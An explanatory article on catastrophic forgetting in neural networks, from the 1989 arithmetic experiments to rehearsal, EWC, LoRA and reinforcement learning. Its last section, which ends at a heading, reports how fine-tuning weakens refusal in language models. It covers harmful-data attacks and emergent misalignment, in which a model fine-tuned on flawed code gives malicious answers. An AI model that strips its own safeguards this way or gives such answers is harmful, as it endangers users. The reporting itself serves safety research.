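# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and its use in AI safety

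## The 1989 finding and why networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. Psychologists described it in 1989 in a network of about a hundred units trained on simple arithmetic. It now matters to developers of large language models because they train each model in stages.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a generally capable base model. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, more specific dataset to follow instructions. Later rounds train it to reason, suit human preferences and refuse harmful requests. Ideally each stage would add to the one before, but *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) says this is almost unachievable in practice because of catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats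 everything after pretraining as one pipeline in which each update can erode the results of earlier ones, including safety training.

A model risks forgetting different things at each stage of training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) lists facts and linguistic knowledge for continued pretraining, habits such as following a particular task format for fine-tuning, and normative commitments for alignment. The habits are brittle, but developers can restore them fairly easily by mixing old examples back into the training data. The loss of normative commitments is harder to detect and repair because these commitments are neither stable nor objective.

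How much models lose is less settled. Among the studies that *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects, Luo and colleagues found that forgetting grew worse with model size, while Haque found that some models degraded sharply and others barely changed. Kotha and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit guess about which task it faces and leaves the underlying abilities in place. Their conclusion bears on the long-standing question of whether a skill that disappears from a network's behaviour is erased, meaning the weights no longer hold it, or hidden, meaning the weights still hold it but the behaviour doesn't show it. A test score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

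### Weights and the order of training

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network stores everything it learns in these weights, and it uses the same weights for every task.

Training adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent. The network receives an example, say the sum 1 + 3, and produces an output. The training program measures the error, often as the squared gap between the output and the target. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation does this for networks with hidden units, which lie between input and output. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

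The calculation uses only the examples in the current set, so it does not count the error when a step ruins the network's answer to an old example outside that set. The order of training therefore matters a great deal. In concurrent training, the program draws at random from all the examples throughout. In sequential training, it works on one set until the network performs well, then moves to another and does not return to the first.

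### Ones, then twos

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen wanted to know whether networks trained by backpropagation could model human memory. Human learning is largely sequential, so in 1989 they trained a network sequentially on simple addition. Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network at McGill University and described its design in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989).

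The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a sum had a block of 12 input units, and the other four input units represented the operation. A digit switched on three neighbouring units in its block, so 1 and 2 shared two units and 1 and 7 shared none. The output used the same code, with 12 units for the tens column of the answer and 12 for the ones column.

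The network learned its addition facts without trouble under concurrent training. McCloskey and Cohen then trained a network on the 17 sums that contain a 1 until it got all of them right, then on the 17 sums that contain a 2. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single pass through the twos and to 30% after two. By the fifteenth pass, the network answered none of the ones correctly. Performance fell sharply early in the new training even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets.

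The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the output was closer to the right number's pattern than to any other number's. A wrong answer therefore looked more like some other number, which is a much worse error than a blurred version of the right one.

Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same result in five runs. They kept the ones and twos sets entirely separate, with 16 sums in each. The average number of ones sums the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the twos, and to 2.8 after five. Networks with 13 or 25 hidden units behaved like those with 50.

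Researchers who worked with neural networks already knew that new learning disturbs old, but they had tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid. People forget too, so a network that forgot at a human rate would have been a decent model of memory. McCloskey and Cohen therefore needed a human benchmark, which they took from a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood.

McLaren (1993) recounts both versions in *APECS*. Barnes and Underwood's subjects learned eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they could give every adjective correctly. They then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. By the time they had nearly mastered it, their recall of the first list had dropped to about 50%. Results from control groups suggested that time alone did not explain the drop.

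The network version had input units for the syllables and extra ones to mark which list was being used, so the two tasks did not contradict each other. The correct response to "dax" was one adjective with the marker for list 1 and a different one with the marker for list 2. Even so, minimal training on the second list erased almost all of what the network had learned from the first. Given "dax" and the first list's marker, the network tended to produce the adjective from the second list. It lost the old answers before it got any of the new ones right.

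McCloskey and Cohen tried the obvious fixes. They changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. They overtrained the network on the first list, in case that made the learning last longer. They also froze some of the weights and altered the target values for the output units. None of these changes reduced the interference to a satisfactory level.

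Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar conclusion using a different task. In a recognition test, a person studies a series of items and then says whether a given item was among them. Ratcliff modelled this with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at the output. A close match between input and output marks an item as familiar. When he presented items in sequence and then tested retention, the networks rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones either declined with further learning or rose and fell erratically, whereas people get better at this with study.

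An encoder can fail in the second way by becoming so good at copying its input that it also copies unfamiliar items, which makes everything look familiar. Ratcliff tested several variants of the model, including one with a stock of prelearned memories and one with a context signal, and none solved the two problems.

### Why shared weights forget

Both networks had enough capacity for both of their tasks, but sequential training did not reach weights that worked for both. The arithmetic network's 102 units learned all the sums when trained on them concurrently. According to McLaren's account, the word-list network reached 100% on both lists when training alternated between them.

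A unit with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Task A has one example, with input (0.1, 1) and target 1. Task B also has one, with input (1, 1) and target 0. With squared error, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input, so every step on task A moves the weights along the direction (0.1, 1), and every step on task B moves them along (1, 1).

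The network starts with both weights at zero and trains on A until the error vanishes. This brings the weights to (0.099, 0.990). w₂ changes ten times as much as w₁ because A's second input is ten times its first. The output on B is then 0.099 + 0.990, or about 1.09, while the target is 0. Both of B's inputs equal 1, so training on B with gradient descent lowers each weight by the same amount, about 0.545, and stops at (−0.446, 0.446). The output on B is now correct, but the output on A has dropped from 1.00 to 0.40.

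| Training | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A only | (0.099, 0.990) | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| A, then B | (−0.446, 0.446) | 0.40 | 0 |
| A and B together | (−1.111, 1.111) | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row gives the weights that concurrent training would find, which solve both tasks exactly. Training on B alone did not reach them because any pair of weights that add up to zero solves B perfectly, and gradient descent moved to the nearest such pair. Protecting A would have required lowering w₁ a lot and raising w₂ slightly, but there were no examples of A to push the weights in that direction.

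In this case, the drop in the output on A is exactly the error on B at the moment of the switch, multiplied by the overlap between the two inputs and divided by the squared length of B's input. The overlap is the sum of the two inputs' position-by-position products, which here is 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.1. The output on A therefore falls by 1.09 × 1.1 / 2, or 0.60. If the overlap had been zero, as with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), training on B would not have changed the output on A.

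The examples in the arithmetic network overlapped a lot. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 have different answers but share the plus sign, all three units for the 5 and two of the three units for the other digit. In a network with hidden units, the overlap that matters most is in the hidden layer, where each example typically activates many units and each unit is activated by many examples. Hidden layers also make the effects of weight changes harder to predict. The two-weight unit's output changes smoothly and predictably as its weights change, but in a network with hidden layers, a small change to the weights can cause a disproportionately large disruption to earlier learning.

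Several early remedies therefore tried to reduce overlap, for instance by training the hidden layer so that each example activated only a few units. They worked up to a point, but they weakened generalisation, the ability to handle new cases sensibly, because it relies on the same overlap that causes forgetting. In the example, training on A had already raised the output on B from 0 to 1.09. This was a problem only because B's target was 0. If the target had been 1, the unit would have got B almost right before seeing it.

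Researchers call the general difficulty the stability–plasticity problem, because a system has to be plastic enough to learn new material and stable enough to keep the old. A lookup table is perfectly stable, since adding an entry doesn't change the others, but it can't handle a case that isn't in the table. An ordinary network trained by backpropagation is closer to the other extreme. One theory is that people manage better because the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex absorbs them slowly, mixed in with older ones.

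Mixing helps the two-weight unit as well. Suppose training on A and then B is repeated for several rounds. The output on A is 0.64 at the end of the second round and 0.79 at the end of the third, and it climbs towards 1 with further rounds, while B is perfect at the end of each round. The output on A improves because each return to A starts from weights that still retain part of what the unit learned earlier.

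### Savings

Hetherington and Seidenberg challenged McCloskey and Cohen on whether the arithmetic network retained anything of the old lesson. They accepted that accuracy had collapsed but doubted that this measured what the weights still held. To test this, they borrowed a method that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had used on human memory in 1885. If material that seems forgotten takes less time to relearn than comparable new material takes to learn, some trace of it must have survived. The difference in time is called savings.

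They trained the network on the ones for 40 epochs and then on the twos for another 40, after which it got 12.5% of the ones correct. They then trained it on a mixed set of 30 sums, made up of the ones and the threes, which were new to it. If the ones had been erased, the network should have relearned them no faster than it learned the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose to 86.3% after three epochs and 97.5% after five.

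These figures are weak evidence for savings, because the network did about as well on the threes over the same five epochs. Much of the early speed may have come from something the two sets had in common, such as weights already suited to addition in general. Stronger evidence comes from the first 25 epochs of retraining, when the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes across ten runs. Hetherington and Seidenberg also checked that the ones were not simply easier. A fresh network trained on the mixed set from the start showed no significant difference between the ones and the threes. So the weights had kept something specific to the ones, though less than the jump from 12.5% to 97.5% suggests.

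A second demonstration used a larger network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words from their spellings. Twenty rounds of training on "pint" spoiled its pronunciation of "tint". Two rounds on "tint" then brought the error on that word below its original level. This fits with savings, but the demonstration included no new word for comparison, and two rounds of training on any single word might have improved its pronunciation.

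If a network retains a trace of a skill, a few reminders should be enough to preserve the skill. Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that real schooling provides these reminders, since children still see the ones after they move on to other sums. Their last simulation phased new sums in and old ones out over five stages. The network trained first on the ones alone, then on the ones with some twos, then on the ones with twos and threes, and so on, until the fifth stage dropped the ones. After 35 epochs without the ones, and 2,730 trials on other sums, the network still got 91% of the ones right. This is an early form of rehearsal, which mixes old examples into new training.

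They cautioned that both their simulations and McCloskey and Cohen's covered single points in a very large space of possible networks and training schedules, and that toy problems could not establish general limits. They also acknowledged that a gradual schedule did not answer Ratcliff, because recognition experiments present items in strict sequence and give people little chance to rehearse.

Hetherington later trained a network on a large body of items before teaching it new items of the same type in sequence. When he used savings to measure how much it forgot, the interference almost disappeared, according to the 1993 workshop summary *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. Language models still forget, even though they get more pretraining than any other networks. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that prolonged pretraining makes them forget more, and *(How) Learning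 Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* sets out to explain this result. One possible reason for the difference is that Hetherington's new items resembled the old ones, whereas fine-tuning often teaches behaviour that is rare in a model's pretraining text.

Savings did not appear in every case. Forgetting that quick retraining can reverse became known as shallow forgetting, and later work found that not all catastrophic forgetting is shallow. Researchers began reporting both how well a network performs on the old material immediately after the new training and how long it needs to relearn that material.

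## Methods that protect earlier learning

Researchers limit forgetting mainly by keeping old material in the training data, penalising changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on, or choosing a training method that changes the model less.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsal, as in the gradual schedule of 1989, is still the most direct remedy, because training again adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the old examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this effect in an idealised case of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If old samples make up a tenth of the data, the best-fitting model gives a tenth of its probability to the old behaviour, and if there are no old samples, it gives that behaviour zero probability.

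Plain rehearsal requires a store of old data, which grows with the number of tasks. Developers who train a released language model further often never had the old data, because most companies that release these models keep the pretraining text private. In 1995, Anthony Robins introduced pseudorehearsal, which does not need the old data. He fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs and mixed these pairs into the new training. The pairs record how the network responded before the new training, so the method needs only a copy of the old network or a list of pairs made with it.

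Random inputs are a poor substitute for natural ones, since random pixels almost never look like a photograph. Generative replay, which Shin and colleagues applied to deep networks in 2017, trains a second network to produce realistic imitations of old inputs. The previous version of the main network then labels them. The developer stores this generator instead of the old data, but must keep it from forgetting too.

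A language model can generate its own rehearsal data, so it doesn't need a separate generator. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With plain training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When they instead froze a copy of the model before each new task and mixed examples generated by the copy into the training data, this eliminated the forgetting.

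They also tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights that normally answers a user's questions. When they gave it only the marker that opens a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a medical trial report and computer code. They then taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the text it had generated. This prevented almost all of the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

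The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Training the model to imitate replay text was less reliable. When the text came from another model's pretraining data, this caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a second new body of text.

Rehearsal can't help a network that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues compared small models of the same size, one pretrained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. This could plausibly explain why Springer and colleagues found that models forget more after prolonged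 pretraining. However, most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights, so it is unclear how soon a large model runs out of capacity.

A developer also has to decide what to rehearse, since nobody can list everything a model knows. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether rehearsing a few skills protects others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, on a Chinese task of judging a writer's stance. Accuracy on four unrelated tests fell by 4.3 percentage points with no rehearsal and by 4.0 when the model rehearsed one other skill. It rose by 1.1 points when the model rehearsed questions and answers covering four skills, written by a frozen copy of itself. Accuracy on the new task rose by about 28 points in all three cases.

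Those runs added the rehearsal examples on top of the new ones. When Cho and colleagues fixed the total at 256 examples and used 59 of them for rehearsal, the gain on a set of medical questions fell from 1.2 points to 0.5. The loss on the worst-affected unrelated test also shrank, from 1.6 points to 0.7.

Average accuracy can hide forgetting too. In one run without rehearsal, 3.56% of the model's answers across the four unrelated tests changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right, so its average score barely moved. Cho and colleagues therefore also counted how many originally correct answers stayed correct. They noted that a newly wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge behind it has been erased.

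### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old examples once training on the new task begins. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reasoned that many settings of a large network's weights solve any given task, so there is probably a solution to a new task B close to the one the network found for an earlier task A. EWC looks for that solution by pulling each weight back towards its value after task A, more strongly for weights that matter more to A.

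The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights, given the data. Write θ for the weights, and D_A and D_B for the data of the two tasks. If the two datasets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B).

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, −L_B(θ). The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect the search. The middle term, the posterior, contains everything the network learned from task A. It gives the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data, and it serves as the prior for task B.

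Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a real network, so EWC approximates it by a Gaussian centred on θ∗_A, the weights at the end of task A. The Gaussian should be narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would greatly increase the loss on task A. The Fisher information matrix, F, sets the width because near a minimum it equals the curvature of the loss. The log of the Gaussian is then −½ (θ − θ∗_A)ᵀ F (θ − θ∗_A), plus a constant.

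The matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ for each weight. Reversing the sign, and adding a factor λ that sets how much the old task counts, gives the loss that EWC minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗_A,i)².

To compute Fᵢ, the program takes an input from task A and samples an output from the network's predicted probabilities. It then calculates how steeply the log probability of that output changes with weight i, squares the result and averages over many inputs and outputs. A weight that hardly affects the predictions gets a value near zero.

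The two-weight unit from the previous section shows what this achieves. Take the loss as half the squared error, which treats the target as the unit's output plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each weight's Fisher information is then the square of its input on task A. The inputs were 0.1 and 1, so F = (0.01, 1). With λ = 1, training on B gives these results:

| Penalty while training on B | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
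|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.446, 0.446) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Equal on both weights, F = (1, 1) | (−0.264, 0.627) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| EWC, F = (0.01, 1) | (−0.969, 0.979) | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Full Fisher matrix | (−1.111, 1.111) | 1.00 | 0 |

EWC keeps w₂ nearly fixed but lets w₁ change a lot, because task A barely depends on w₁. An equal penalty restrains both weights, which worsens performance on task A and prevents the unit from learning task B.

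Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network. They made a series of tasks from images of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as soon as it began the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally slowed the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned many of these tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors, whereas networks trained with earlier methods had learned two at most.

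A harder test of EWC used sets of ten Atari games, drawn from those that the same kind of agent could already play at human level or better. Each game counted for at most 1 point, so the maximum was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, since the agent never managed more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned to play several. But the agent also came back to each game several times, kept a store of recent experience for each one and had a few weights reserved for each. The result is good evidence that EWC helps, but it doesn't show that EWC would have been enough on its own.

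The last row of the table shows the drawback of the diagonal approximation. On task A, a fall in w₂ can make up for a rise in w₁, and only the off-diagonal entries represent this. With the full matrix, the penalty in this small example equals the loss on A exactly, so the unit solves both tasks. With the diagonal alone, the unit can't solve both at any value of λ. Setting λ to 100 raises the output on A to 0.94 but leaves the output on B at 0.54.

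Ferenc Huszár raised a different objection in 2018, which applies from the third task onwards. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed one penalty for each finished task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. But the weights at the end of task B already reflect task A, because A's penalty applied while the network learned B. Keeping A's penalty while learning a third task therefore counts A twice. Huszár's version uses a single penalty, centred on the weights at the end of the most recent finished task, and adds together the Fisher values of all the finished tasks.

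Implementations also differ in how they compute the Fisher information, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them. The most common shortcut uses the correct labels instead of the network's own predictions, and adds up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring the sum, so positive and negative gradients cancel. Using the correct labels can leave EWC protecting nothing. The two-weight unit, for example, fits task A perfectly, so its error there is zero, and so is the computed importance of both weights.

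The shortcut does less damage in practice. On Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks, average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.4% with the shortcut and 84.9% with the exact calculation. The shortcut therefore kept most of EWC's benefit. But the exact calculation on only 500 examples reached 84.6% in about the same time, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

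### Changing the model less

A developer can also restrict which weights training may alter. Frozen layers don't change, but changes to the other layers can still spoil the old behaviour. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000.

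Deleting a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly. A skill lost during LoRA training is therefore hidden rather than erased, because all the weights that produced it are still in place.

LoRA, which trains fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning, doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. Biderman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it learns less and forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found that it learned less but forgot more when they taught mathematics to a model with 205 million weights. They used the same small learning rate for every method, so they didn't compare the methods at their best, but their result does show that training fewer weights doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

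Reinforcement learning limits change in another way. The model produces its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the model imitates answers from elsewhere. Researchers call training on the model's own current output "on-policy".

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised training. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old tasks. As models improved at the new task, their scores on old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

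Of the quantities they then tested, the best predictor of forgetting under either method was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. If π₀ and π are the two models' probabilities for each answer y, it equals Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)), averaged over the prompts. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, the change in the weights accounted for 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information. This counts somewhat against EWC's approach, because large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting and small ones sometimes caused a lot.

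The image network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose it is given a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, which pushes the network towards 0.625 on "4" and 0.375 on "8". Of all the distributions that are always right, this is the closest to the original. Supervised training might instead label every even digit "8", which is equally correct but much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof swaps π and π₀ in the distance formula, which gives a distance of 0.22 for the reinforcement learning distribution and 1.20 for the one that always answers "8".

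If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behavior, supervised training with the right labels should preserve earlier learning as well as reinforcement learning does. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that solved the digit task with the least KL divergence from the original model, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

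Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found an even larger gap. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Supervised training raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. They too attributed the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data, although KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. The model also forgot little under supervised training if it wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

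In a November 2026 reply, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach attributed much of this gap to the training settings. When they reran the Llama experiment with different settings for supervised training, the model matched GRPO on MMLU and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. In a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but kept scores on the old ones 9 points higher. Researchers who choose settings by the new task's score alone will tend to pick those that cause the most forgetting.

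Joshi and colleagues also tested a successor to *RL's Razor*, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and others introduced in 2026. In SDFT, a copy of the model sees an expert's answer and acts as the teacher. The student writes its own answer without seeing the expert's, and training moves its word-by-word predictions towards the teacher's. After careful tuning, supervised training was about as good as SDFT on chemistry and tool use. It was clearly worse on questions from the American bar exam, where it gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5 with a loss of at most 3 points allowed on old tasks. So on-policy training still has an advantage, but a smaller one than the earlier comparisons suggested.

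Most of the forgetting in these runs was on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell relatively little. The models may have kept the knowledge but lost some of the ability to express it. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same skill in both formats to find out.

Models trained with reinforcement learning on a series of tasks also forget earlier ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They measured accuracy on each task right after training on it and again after all five.

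| Method | Average just after each task | Average after all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GSPO was the best of the existing reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried. Their own method, CPO, is based on EWC. It estimates each weight's importance from how far the weight moved while the model learned an earlier task, then penalises further changes to the weights that moved most. This avoids computing Fisher information, which for a large model takes extra passes through the network and extra memory for every weight. The choice of weights matters, because protecting the same number at random gave 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO.

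The shape of the penalty matters just as much. CPO penalises the absolute size of each weight change. With a squared penalty like EWC's, the final average was only 57.4%. Squaring barely penalises small changes, which add up across a very large number of weights.

On-policy training alone did not prevent forgetting in robot models under plain sequential training. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when training combined a large pretrained model, LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning, but catastrophic forgetting when any one of the three was missing.

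Recent work on language models relies mostly on low learning rates, LoRA, on-policy training and rehearsal data written by the model itself. EWC in its original form serves mainly as a baseline. The largest language model in these experiments had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the experiments don't show which methods the companies behind those models use.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

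Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. This is more optimistic than the evidence above warrants, and Sutton has a commercial interest in the claim because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company created to build agents that learn continuously.

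Continual backprop was designed to prevent loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new, rather than catastrophic forgetting. A network can have either problem without the other. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks trained on a long series of tasks can lose plasticity until they do no better than a shallow network. Continual backprop keeps a network plastic by regularly resetting a small fraction of its least-used units to random values. New learning can then use those units, which may spare old skills some damage, but nothing in the procedure checks whether the old skills survive.

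Reducing forgetting can even make it harder for a network to learn new tasks. Under EWC, each finished task raises the penalty for changing some of the weights, which leaves fewer weights free for later tasks. Rehearsal avoids this as long as the network has spare capacity. The heavily pretrained model that Marek and colleagues taught Spanish had none. With a strong rehearsal penalty, such models kept their English but failed to reach the target for Spanish.

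## How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Language models usually get more training after their safety training. Once a model has learned to refuse harmful requests, its developer may publish the weights or sell fine-tuning as a service. Customers then train the model on their own data, such as maths problems or support conversations. This makes the model better at the customer's task, but it often refuses fewer harmful requests afterwards.

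Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning weakens safety training in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 requests that the developers' own policies prohibit, had GPT-4 rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and counted the replies that scored 5. Fine-tuning for one pass through Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of replies scoring 5 from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. They suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be helpful might have made them less likely to refuse.

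Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. After one pass of fine-tuning on another ordinary instruction dataset, their harmfulness scores rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model did no better than the 14-billion-weight one.

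### Forgetting, new learning and generalisation

Researchers often call any loss of refusal forgetting, but harmless data, harmful data and narrowly bad data change a model in different ways.

Harmless data contains no harmful requests, so it doesn't contradict the safety training. Refusal may weaken simply because the new training changes weights that refusal depends on, just as training on the twos addition facts made a network forget the ones in a 1989 experiment. This explanation is the closest match to catastrophic forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tested refusal alongside earlier skills such as code and mathematics, and scores on most of them rose and fell together as the training settings changed. This suggests that harsh settings damage refusal as part of a wider loss.

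Harmless data may also teach a model to comply, since nearly every example shows it doing what the user asked. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, averaged over six task orders. The share of harmless but dangerous-looking questions it refused fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, so it had become more compliant with both kinds of request. *DataShield* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply, because the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

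A general increase in compliance doesn't explain every case. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning made Gemma-3-1B much more likely to comply with harmful requests but hardly more likely to comply with ordinary ones. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant with harmful requests and less compliant with ordinary ones.

Harmful data pairs harmful requests with the answers a safe model would refuse to give. Training on it teaches the model a new answer to the same kind of request, so even a model with a perfect memory would change. The word-list network of 1989, by contrast, had a marker for each list, so it could in principle keep both answers. After training on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of reply to 88.8% of the test requests, up from 1.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also used ten examples and reports a similar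 collapse in safety in Gemma-2-2B and in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights.

Fine-tuning a model on bad data about one narrow subject can change its behavior on very different subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), this misalignment affected about 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's.

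This looks like generalisation, in which the model learns from the code what sort of character would write it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control that supports this reading. When the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. If training on the code had merely overwritten weights that safety depends on, both versions should have caused similar misalignment.

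Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment even in models without safety training, so forgetting that training can't be the cause in those models. They traced it to internal features that represent misaligned characters. In the "persona subspace" experiments, blocking a few such directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

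A model can also drift back towards its state before safety training while a bad persona grows stronger. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that training on bad data strengthens features linked to deception and manipulation while weakening those linked to safety. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that a shift towards darker characters is only part of the explanation. Because the drift and the stronger persona can produce the same behaviour, researchers need controls such as the security course, or experiments on the model's internals, to tell them apart.

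Models often keep their general abilities when fine-tuning makes them refuse less. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs without protection, scores on the first two tasks ended at most 2.3 points below their peak on average, far less than the change in refusal. A model also needs some ability to give a harmful answer, so a low harmful-response rate is reassuring only if the model still does other things well. In the multilingual experiments, harmful compliance often dropped to zero when training ran beyond three epochs, apparently because the models had stopped working properly.

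### The first few words

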